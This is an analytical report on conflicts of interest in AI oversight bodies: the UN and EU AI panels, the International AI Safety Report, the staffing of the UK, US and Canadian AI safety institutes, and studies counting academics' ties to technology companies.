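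### Criticism of the UN panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. That month, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not established the panel's independence and that outsiders had no good way to check it. They had no evidence that companies or governments had captured the panel, and they said they did not doubt its members' integrity.

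The report listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues note that the foundation's wealth comes from the technology industry. The report did not give the amounts donated or any conditions on the donations, and it included no declarations of individual members' interests. A donor to the whole panel has less influence over a member than an employer does, but without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much the panel depends on the money.

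The article discloses the critics' own ties. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. If anything, these ties should have made the article more favorable to the panel and its donors, so they give readers little reason to discount it.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's evidence. The report warned that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on material from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores and forecasts of how quickly AI agents will manage longer tasks. This would be a problem even if no panel member had ties to a company, because a panel that summarises slanted literature will repeat its bias.

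The panel had a limited choice of evidence, because its job is to summarise existing research and companies hold much of the data on advanced models. It could still have marked which findings came from the company whose product they described. Readers could then have given those findings less weight when they were reassuring and perhaps more when they were alarming. Tucker and colleagues ask for something similar, an explanation of how the panel corrects for the source of its evidence.

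They also objected, for reasons unrelated to companies, that the report gave too much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. The report's priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and it did not explain how the panel had chosen these priorities. It also presented a broad consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point", so readers could not tell whether or where the company employees and the academics had disagreed.

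Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to publish its methods, deliberations and disagreements. They also asked for full declarations from every member, details of all funding, a common pool for donors to pay into, and a permanent committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal. They wanted the panel's scientific work to be clearly separate from its secretariat, because the UN digital office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policies to promote. The UN partly answers this last point in its FAQ, which says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

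On 25 September 2026, four days after the UN's AI panel published its assessment of the OpenAI incident, the British news outlet Byline Times raised the question of who funds the panel's members. *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

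A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a tie to the company, and its importance depends on what the funder stands to gain. An investor who still owns shares profits if the company does well, while someone who gave money to OpenAI in its early days as a non-profit might have no financial stake left. Both might favour certain research for reasons of their own, and a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to please either of them.

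The panel found that OpenAI's safeguards had failed to keep pace with what its agents could do and that basic cybersecurity had been lacking, so bias towards the company cannot easily explain the panel's assessment. But a donor who invests in AI companies may also fund people who warn about AI, and a member with such a donor could have an interest in raising alarm. Published declarations would let readers consider whether each member might be biased towards the company or towards alarm. The EU's form covers non-profits as well as companies, so it would catch such ties if the donor had supported a member's research in the past five years.

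### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a government-commissioned summary of research on the risks of advanced AI. It has had one chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. According to Kahl, Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. His last documented term as chair ended in March 2026.

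This arrangement makes the chair's independence more important than that of any one member of the EU or UN panel, because a chair can shape the whole report by choosing its writers, while a professor on a panel of 60 can be outvoted. The arrangement also protects the report if the chair is careful, since no company or government can put its own writer on the team without the chair's agreement.

In April 2025 the British government announced that it would pay £720,000 to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, to employ researchers and writers for the report. It awarded the contract without competition, on the grounds that the writers had to answer to the chair. Before awarding it, officials assessed conflicts of interest, as British law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required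 the government only to confirm that officials had done the assessment.

Kahl stresses that an assessment being confidential does not mean it is missing, and makes no allegation against Bengio. Publishing the assessment might not settle much about company influence, because an assessment of a contract need not cover whether a particular writer owns shares in Google or used to work for OpenAI. Readers would need declarations from the writers themselves to know that.

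If the EU panel, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report all gave the same warning, it should count as fewer than three separate confirmations, because one prominent scientist is involved in all three and they draw on much the same published research.

### How drug regulators and climate scientists handle interests

Other scientific bodies have dealt with conflicts of interest for longer, and they differ mainly in how much they make public. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The table lists their practices alongside those of the three AI bodies.

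| Body | What the public can learn about conflicts of interest |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each member's disclosure form, in a searchable database |
| EU AI Act panel | Each member's declaration, online but hidden from search engines |
| WHO | Members' interests, which the WHO discloses before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | That a permanent committee reviews members' confidential disclosures |
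| UN AI panel | Members' short biographies, and that they must disclose their interests to the UN |
| International AI Safety Report | That British officials assessed conflicts before awarding the Mila contract |

In their rules, the EU's AI panel is closest to the medicines agency, and the UN's is closest to the IPCC. Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel should move to the most open end of this range, because the panel itself warned in its report about the concentration of power in a few companies. The EU has shown that AI experts will accept such openness, since it found 60 who were willing to publish their declarations, including Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel.

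Openness doesn't guarantee impartial advice, though. The medicines agency was a defendant in the case that ICCL cited as a warning. A database lets outsiders find a conflict, but officials still have to decide what to do about it, and if they decide badly, the database is mostly useful for litigation. Experiments have also found that people often fail to discount advice by the right amount after learning of a conflict, which is another reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

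The IPCC's confidential approach has some advantages. Scientists may be more candid about a spouse's job or a small investment if only a committee will read about it. The committee can also understand a complicated tie better than most newspaper readers, and it can order a scientist to step aside. But the public has to trust the committee, so confidentiality can protect the quality of the advice without giving the public much evidence that the advice is trustworthy.

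The IPCC also has safeguards that the UN's AI panel lacked when it began. A meeting of all its member governments sets its conflict-of-interest policy, so the scientists do not write their own rules. Each assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, which gives reviewers time to find slanted claims. But governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the worst threat to the IPCC's independence.

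The AI panel avoids that political filter, but it has to report every year on a much faster-moving subject. It can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one on OpenAI, which get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. When there is less time for review, readers have to rely more on the people who wrote the text, so they have more reason to care who pays them.

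## Who governments hire for their AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes employ people to test models, often before release. Hiring them is therefore a bigger commitment for a government than appointing an expert panel, whose members advise part-time and keep their other jobs. The best-documented case is the UK AI Security Institute, whose leaders have come from universities, AI companies and, most often, the government.

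### Britain's leaders

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair that June, the department had one specialist in the most advanced AI, a researcher who had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop safety tests because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

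The first two researchers the taskforce named were academics. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his post as associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report* says the taskforce "recruited top professors from Cambridge and Oxford". But the taskforce introduced both men by their expertise and did not mention their independence from AI companies. The same report lists DeepMind and Microsoft among the places where other members of the team had worked.

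Company researchers soon got senior jobs too. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. By then, Krueger had returned to academia and advocacy. Hogarth seemed proudest of hiring Irving, and recalled that a potential recruit had doubted the government would ever get someone like him.

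These labels oversimplify both careers. Summerfield, the professor, had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Leung, the company hire, had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked there from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, and the centre was part of Oxford for much of that time.

The UK institute's directors have all come from government. The first, Oliver Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont replaced him in October 2025, after Ilott was promoted within the department. Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the choice as a step towards security and defence and away from safety.

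Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and led the effort to set up the institute. He then became a visiting fellow at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, but he is a policy adviser and start-up founder, not a safety researcher. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had helped run the institute's research unit, became chief strategy officer at the same time as de Zoete's appointment. De Zoete and Burnikell both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors at the end of November.

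Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

| Leader | Came from | Main role at the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | Chair from 2023 |
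| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director from 2023 |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Helped to plan the research, 2023 |
| Oliver Ilott | Civil service | Director, 2023–2025 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, 2024–2026; now vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director from 2024, later chief scientist |
| Christopher Summerfield | Oxford | Research director from 2024 |
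| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Interim director, 2025–2026 |
| Henry de Zoete | Government advice, then an Oxford fellowship | Director from August 2026 |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 |

Three of the ten came from university research and two from AI companies. One more hire from a company would have made the two groups equal, so the table is no evidence that the government prefers university researchers.

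Information on more junior staff is vaguer. The AI Security Institute's *About* page says that its more than 100 technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but not how many came from each. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also lists the intelligence agencies.

### Shares, secondments and later jobs

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, which the institute would be testing. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he agreed to on becoming chair. He sold his shares in three AI companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from a fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI firm, although the department did not consider it a conflict.

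The price was unusual because Hogarth received what the shares were worth in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value on the day of sale. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including his own actions. Hogarth called the decision "expensive". The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. That is a 225-fold rise, although an early investor's shares would have gained less because the company has issued many new ones since.

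This is much stricter than the rule for the EU's scientific panel, whose members must declare a large shareholding but need not sell it. Under the same agreement, Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but stayed out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to pass on private information, and to stay out of the institute's purchasing decisions if he had a financial interest in the supplier.

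The published agreement covers only Hogarth, the taskforce's chair. The taskforce promised in 2023 that other appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but it did not say whether researchers arriving from OpenAI or Google had to sell their shares. The researchers' holdings matter more than Hogarth's for the accuracy of a test, since the researchers design the tests and interpret the results.

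Someone on secondment works at the institute while still employed elsewhere, which is a more direct tie to an outside employer than past employment. In 2023 the taskforce took two secondees, the co-founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The institute later agreed on ways to exchange staff with its Canadian counterpart, and neither arrangement involved an AI company.

More recent records suggest that the institute prefers to hire staff directly rather than take them on secondment. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 well-paid staff whom the institute appointed without the usual open competition, as reported for April to September 2025. All 15 got two-year temporary posts, and none was a secondee. The same list shows that other departments did use secondments, with four professors going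 to the Foreign Office and 12 lawyers to the competition regulator.

A temporary civil servant, unlike a secondee from Google, has no current employer in the industry to please. But they will need another job in two years, and AI companies are an obvious place to look. The institute pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to return.

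It is hard to say how the prospect of returning to an AI company would affect someone's work. A tester might go easy on a future employer, but could also impress one by finding serious flaws, since companies hire people who are good at breaking models. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of Anthropic and Google. Having staff with company backgrounds has evidently not stopped it from finding faults, though this doesn't show whether a different team would have found more.

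Staff who leave the institute are subject to government rules meant to stop former officials from selling inside information or influence to a new employer. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) considered both risks when Liam Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff to the prime minister, wanted an external affairs job at Anthropic. He had not worked for the institute, but a tester who has seen a rival company's unreleased model would have more valuable information than most political aides.

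Nobody has published a count of where the institute's staff go when they leave. Among its leaders, Krueger returned to a university and Beaumont to an intelligence agency, while Leung divided her time between the institute and Stanford. The engineers are younger and in more demand, so the leaders' moves are probably a poor guide to theirs. The two-year terms on the Commission's list start to run out in spring 2027, so it should soon be possible to collect evidence about the engineers' next jobs.

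### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The hardest case for Britain's rules involved Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was outside the institute. He had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later the prime minister's AI adviser. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. His move to Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He intended to stay on as ARIA's chair.

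Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

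Clifford resigned before the government replied. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed on safeguards in August. Under the safeguards, Clifford would have stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from the company.

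McDonald let Clifford remain as chair until 6 November, under stricter terms:

- ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic in that time.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could affect the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He could not use his position, or seem to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards.

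The word "disproportionate" leaves a gap in the recusal rule. Clifford could apparently have taken part in a decision that helped every AI company equally, even though it would help Anthropic too. Closing the gap might have been impractical, because so much of ARIA's research involves AI that a stricter rule could have kept its chair out of much of its business. That is a good reason to think recusal was the wrong remedy. McDonald did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal, although he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

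The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* relays a report that ARIA also buys services from Anthropic, among other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings and could not see them. If so, the safeguards may have protected ARIA's judgement quite well. But few outsiders could have checked, and Clifford decided to leave only four days after the arrangement became public.

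The dispute also makes it harder to generalize about what "the government" values, because officials thought they could manage the conflict between Clifford's two roles and Members of Parliament disagreed. In a second letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Business and Trade Committee chair Liam Byrne asked how far the department had considered the appearance of a conflict, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies. MPs have more reason than officials to care how an appointment looks because they answer to voters, while officials need the people they hire to be good at the job.

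### The American and Canadian institutes

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The Star put the center's 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the £66 million a year that the British institute lists.

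The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the White House on economic policy. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The appointment of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety caused trouble. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, then co-founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He had also sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

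In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly objected to his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many people objected.

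Christiano had worked at OpenAI and was a trustee of the Anthropic body that elects some of the company's directors, a role he gave up when he joined the institute. But the reported complaint was about a movement rather than his company ties, so a professor with the same beliefs and friends would have been open to the same complaint.

The complaint has some merit, because a reputation for warning about AI can bias a tester, just as owning shares in an AI company can. But people who think a risk is serious are the most likely to spend years studying it, so a rule against strong prior views would exclude many specialists. It would also have to exclude people known for dismissing the risk. A better safeguard is to publish the tests, or at least let sceptical colleagues repeat them.

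The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, went ahead with the new leadership team in April 2024, saying she had picked its members because they were the best in their fields. The team also included Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, as senior adviser, so the American institute, like the British one, mixed academics with people from outside academia.

American law is stricter than the EU panel's rules about ties to prospective employers. Section 208 of the federal criminal code generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. An institute employee in talks with OpenAI would therefore normally have to stop testing its models. The law does not cover employees who hope to work for OpenAI but are not in talks with it.

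Canada relies on academics most openly. It launched its institute in November 2024 and gave part of the research programme to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR is a non-profit that supports researchers who mostly stay at their universities. Two professors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, became the programme's co-directors. The government gave separate work on its own priorities to the National Research Council, a public laboratory.

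This could reflect a belief that professors are more independent, but it could equally be that each government hired from the strongest talent nearby. Canada's best-known AI research centres grew up around universities in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and CIFAR had been running the country's national AI strategy since 2017. Britain, by contrast, has Google DeepMind in London.

### Independence or skill

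Britain's taskforce does not seem to have hired mainly for independence. Hogarth's main performance indicator was the team's combined years of experience with the most advanced AI, which rose from about 50 in September 2023 to 150 in November and 168 in January 2024. This measure probably favoured company staff, because companies build most of the leading models. It would have counted ten years at OpenAI as a strength and given no credit for independence from industry.

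The reasons for skipping open competition were similar. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute needed to move fast and wanted skills that the government did not have. Its candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission allowed it to appoint people who passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to questions about such appointments also cites skills not currently available to the civil service. Seven of the 15 people on the Commission's list had engineering jobs, and universities are not an obvious place to recruit for roles such as software engineering manager.

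Independence does appear in the AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisements for its two top jobs. *Chief Research Officer* requires a significant body of research on frontier AI and the "independence required of a public institution". *Director AISI* makes the director responsible for securing AI companies' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust". Both treat independence as a way of behaving in the job, so a candidate from Google could meet the standard and a professor eager to please Google could fail it.

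The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings, in which governments want an independent institution and hire skilled people from wherever they can. The taskforce's neutral third party was the government, not the individual researchers. Hogarth's share sale fits this well, because the department chose a chair who understood the industry and then removed his financial interest, rather than looking for one who had never invested in AI.

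Former company staff may be especially useful to an institute that cannot force companies to share information, because someone who has trained a leading model at OpenAI knows roughly what to ask about. The Star reports that the British institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models.

The same weakness would limit the institute's independence even if its staff were all professors with no company ties. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal right to test a model before release and relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days.

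None of this rules out a preference for academics among equally skilled candidates. To detect one, a researcher would need to know who applied, who received offers and who turned them down. Salaries also affect who accepts, because £145,000 is a large pay cut for a senior company researcher and a pay rise for many lecturers. If the institute still hires heavily from companies, it may be trying hard to recruit their staff or attracting the few who care more about safety than money. Those few would be less biased towards their old employers than one would assume from their CVs.

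## How many academics have ties to technology companies

A government that picks professors over company employees gets independent advice only if the professors have no company ties. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties expected the EU to find plenty of academics without conflicts of interest. Anyone testing that expectation has to count academics' company ties using public records kept for other purposes.

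### What public records show and miss

| Record | Ties it shows | Ties it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Author affiliations on papers | Company jobs, and joint papers with company staff | Grants, gifts, consulting, and jobs that produced no papers |
| Funding statements in papers | Grants that the authors acknowledge | Grants they leave out, and company salaries |
| CVs | Past jobs, fellowships and awards | Whatever the person omits, and everything about people who publish no CV |
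| Companies' lists of awards | Publicly announced grants and fellowships | Private gifts and contracts |

None of these records normally shows whether a researcher owns shares in a company or hopes to work there.

Gaps in the records can greatly change a count. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used software to sort AI preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) by their authors' employers. The software found at least one company author on 22% of 44,832 preprints from 2025, but could not classify more than a third of them. When they checked 50 of the unclassified preprints by hand, 38% had a company author. If those 50 were typical, the true share of all preprints with a company author was about 36%, give or take five percentage points. Counting every unclassified preprint as academic would then have missed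 more than a third of the preprints with company authors.

### Social media research in leading journals

The most careful count concerns research on social media, not AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X as follows:

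1. A database of scientific papers supplied the authors' past employers, co-authors and acknowledged funders.
2. Public announcements by Meta and Google showed who had won their grants and fellowships.
3. The team confirmed every funding and employment tie in a source other than the database.
4. A paper counted as tied if any author had a tie recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules, which look back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

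By this standard, 49% of the papers had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. Only 20% disclosed one anywhere, even counting a company affiliation next to an author's name or a line in the acknowledgements, and 13% explicitly declared a competing interest. Another 227 papers declared no competing interests, but the team found ties for 42% of them.

The most common tie was past collaboration, meaning a paper written with a company's employee. Some authors may have thought that one joint paper with someone at Meta was not worth declaring, but that probably doesn't explain most of the missing disclosures, because the mix of jobs, grants and collaborations was similar in papers that disclosed their ties and papers that did not.

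Ties are much less common among individual authors than among papers. Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had a tie: 14% to Meta, 8% to Google, 6% to Microsoft and 1% to X, with some tied to more than one. A paper counts as tied if any one of its authors is, so the share of papers with ties can be much higher than the share of authors. If each author had a 21% chance of a tie, and ties fell at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51% chance of including a tied author, and a paper with ten authors a 91% chance. The share of papers with ties therefore tends to rise as research teams grow, even if academics become no closer to companies.

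Company support went mostly to a small group. The team counted the years in which each author received funding from a company or collaborated with it, counting two companies in one year as two. Authors averaged 1.27 of these "company-years", with a maximum of 33. The top tenth of authors had 79% of the total, or about ten company-years each. Some concentration is inevitable when most people have no ties, but if everyone with ties had received equal support, the top tenth would have had only about 48%.

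The best-known researchers were the least likely to be independent. Authors with three or more papers in the collection probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This may be partly because people who write more papers have more co-authors, and so more chances of a tie. The study also cannot establish whether companies seek out prominent academics or help make them prominent. Most academics in the field have no detectable tie, but those a minister is likely to hear of first usually do.

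### Editors, reviewers and the 80% estimate

Some of the academics who decide what journals publish also have ties to technology companies. The team identified 80 academic editors who had handled 167 of the papers, and 34% of the editors had ties to one of the companies. About a third of the 167 papers had an editor whose tie was recent enough to disclose, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie.

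The team also found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties were by the editor's own recent co-authors. It found no such case among editors without ties. But 11% is only about six papers, too few to say much about editors in general.

Most reviewers are anonymous. The team found 82 who had agreed to let the journal name them, and 30% had a recent tie. It used this figure to estimate how many papers had no company ties among their authors, editors or reviewers:

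1. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie through an author or editor.
2. The team assumed that each of the other 101 had two reviewers, who were as likely to have ties as the named ones.
3. The chance that at least one of two such reviewers has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which adds about 51 papers.

This rough version gives 83%, slightly above the team's own estimate of 79.9%, which had a plausible range of 74% to 85%. So *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* concludes that at most one paper in five was independent of industry throughout.

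The 80% figure includes papers whose only tie is that one of two reviewers recently worked with a company employee, which is a much weaker connection than a company influencing the paper. It also relies on reviewers who agreed to be named, who may differ from those who stayed anonymous.

However, the search missed many ties. For the editors whose CVs the team could compare with the public data, that data revealed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor. Most of the missing years involved money from Meta or Google.

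Many of the missing years probably belong to people the study had already counted, because company support is so concentrated. The true number of tied papers could not be seven times higher in any case. The check also covered only funding. Collaboration, the most common tie, is easier to find because it usually produces a joint paper. Still, the 49% is best read as a minimum, since the study could not detect unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats or consulting.

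Such a search can miss ties like those the team itself declared. Two members gave a paid talk at Amazon. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences, and those two members' university centre has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. Outsiders cannot check how the study classified anyone because the team withheld its data to protect the privacy of the people in it.

### Counts of AI papers

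Studies of AI research cover many more papers but examine each one less closely. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, by Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg, covers 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced chatbots. Their software searched the authors' affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and found a company author on 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024.

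Company authors alone wrote 2.68% of the papers, and about a quarter combined company and non-company authors. Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, even if a professor employed only by a university wrote it with an engineer employed only by Google. The professor in that case has a tie to Google, but a weaker one than the word "conflict" suggests.

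Counting funders instead of employers gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The share was below 1% in 1998, reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers.

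Both studies cover ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology. Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies had funded 11% of the papers there, while Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 32% of papers at ACL and 35% at EMNLP. The studies cover different periods and count different kinds of ties. A Google employee's salary funds the work but is not acknowledged as a grant, and authors may also leave out free computing power or forget to mention a funder. The funding study also omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because its database did not include it.

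Company-funded papers get a disproportionate share of attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. The social media papers with company ties also had about twice the impact of the others in science, the news and policy documents. Better data, researchers and publicity could all contribute to this.

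The share of AI papers with company authors seems to have peaked. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the share peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern for papers with both company and university authors. But companies may be publishing less at conferences, in which case the decline is weak evidence that professors have become more independent.

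The rate of collaboration with industry varies by field as well as by year, so a single figure for "AI research" would hide differences between fields. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), 11% of machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2024 involved collaboration with industry, while the share in research on the web and search engines has stayed between 40% and 60%.

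Counts of papers also leave out money that goes to institutions. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, listed the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the ten that supported the most conferences. Top sponsors often gave a conference more than $50,000 in return for benefits such as advertising and access to potential recruits. A professor with no company grant may still present at such a conference or have a student whose travel the sponsors paid for.

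### The Grey Hoodie Project

An older study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), searched the CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, at any point in their careers. The narrower of its two measures, direct funding, covered grants and awards to the professor. The broader measure added student fellowships and any past work for a company, including internships. The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists.

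The study's best-known figures are that 52% of the professors had received direct funding and 84% had some tie. Both figures exclude professors whose records had too little information to judge, who made up at least 44% of the sample. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible share, if none of the unknown cases had ties, and the highest, if all of them did.

| Group and tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
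|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI ethics authors, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| AI ethics authors, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The AI ethics authors were professors with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. The figure was 58% both for them and for all the professors who worked on AI, so companies seem to have funded AI professors in general rather than singling out their critics.

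Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie. This sample is tiny, but it is closer to public advice than the other samples are, because such articles are meant to influence people outside the field.

Later accounts have overstated the figures. Princeton CITP states that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding. That appears to be the Grey Hoodie figure, which covers only four elite universities, leaves out unknown cases, and includes people whose only tie was a student internship. Abdalla and Abdalla warned that their results do not apply to all academics, since money and computing power go disproportionately to elite universities.

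### Academic safety researchers

A search found no count of company ties among academic AI safety researchers. The closest thing to a list of the field is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences, with 20,690 authors. It examines how often the safety and ethics communities work together, so it sorts authors by topic rather than by who pays them.

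In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 795 papers on AI safety and reliability from six American universities with 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups in a footnote, but give no figure. They also note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. If both observations are right, counting ties by the affiliations listed on papers would make academic safety researchers look more independent than counting them by CVs.

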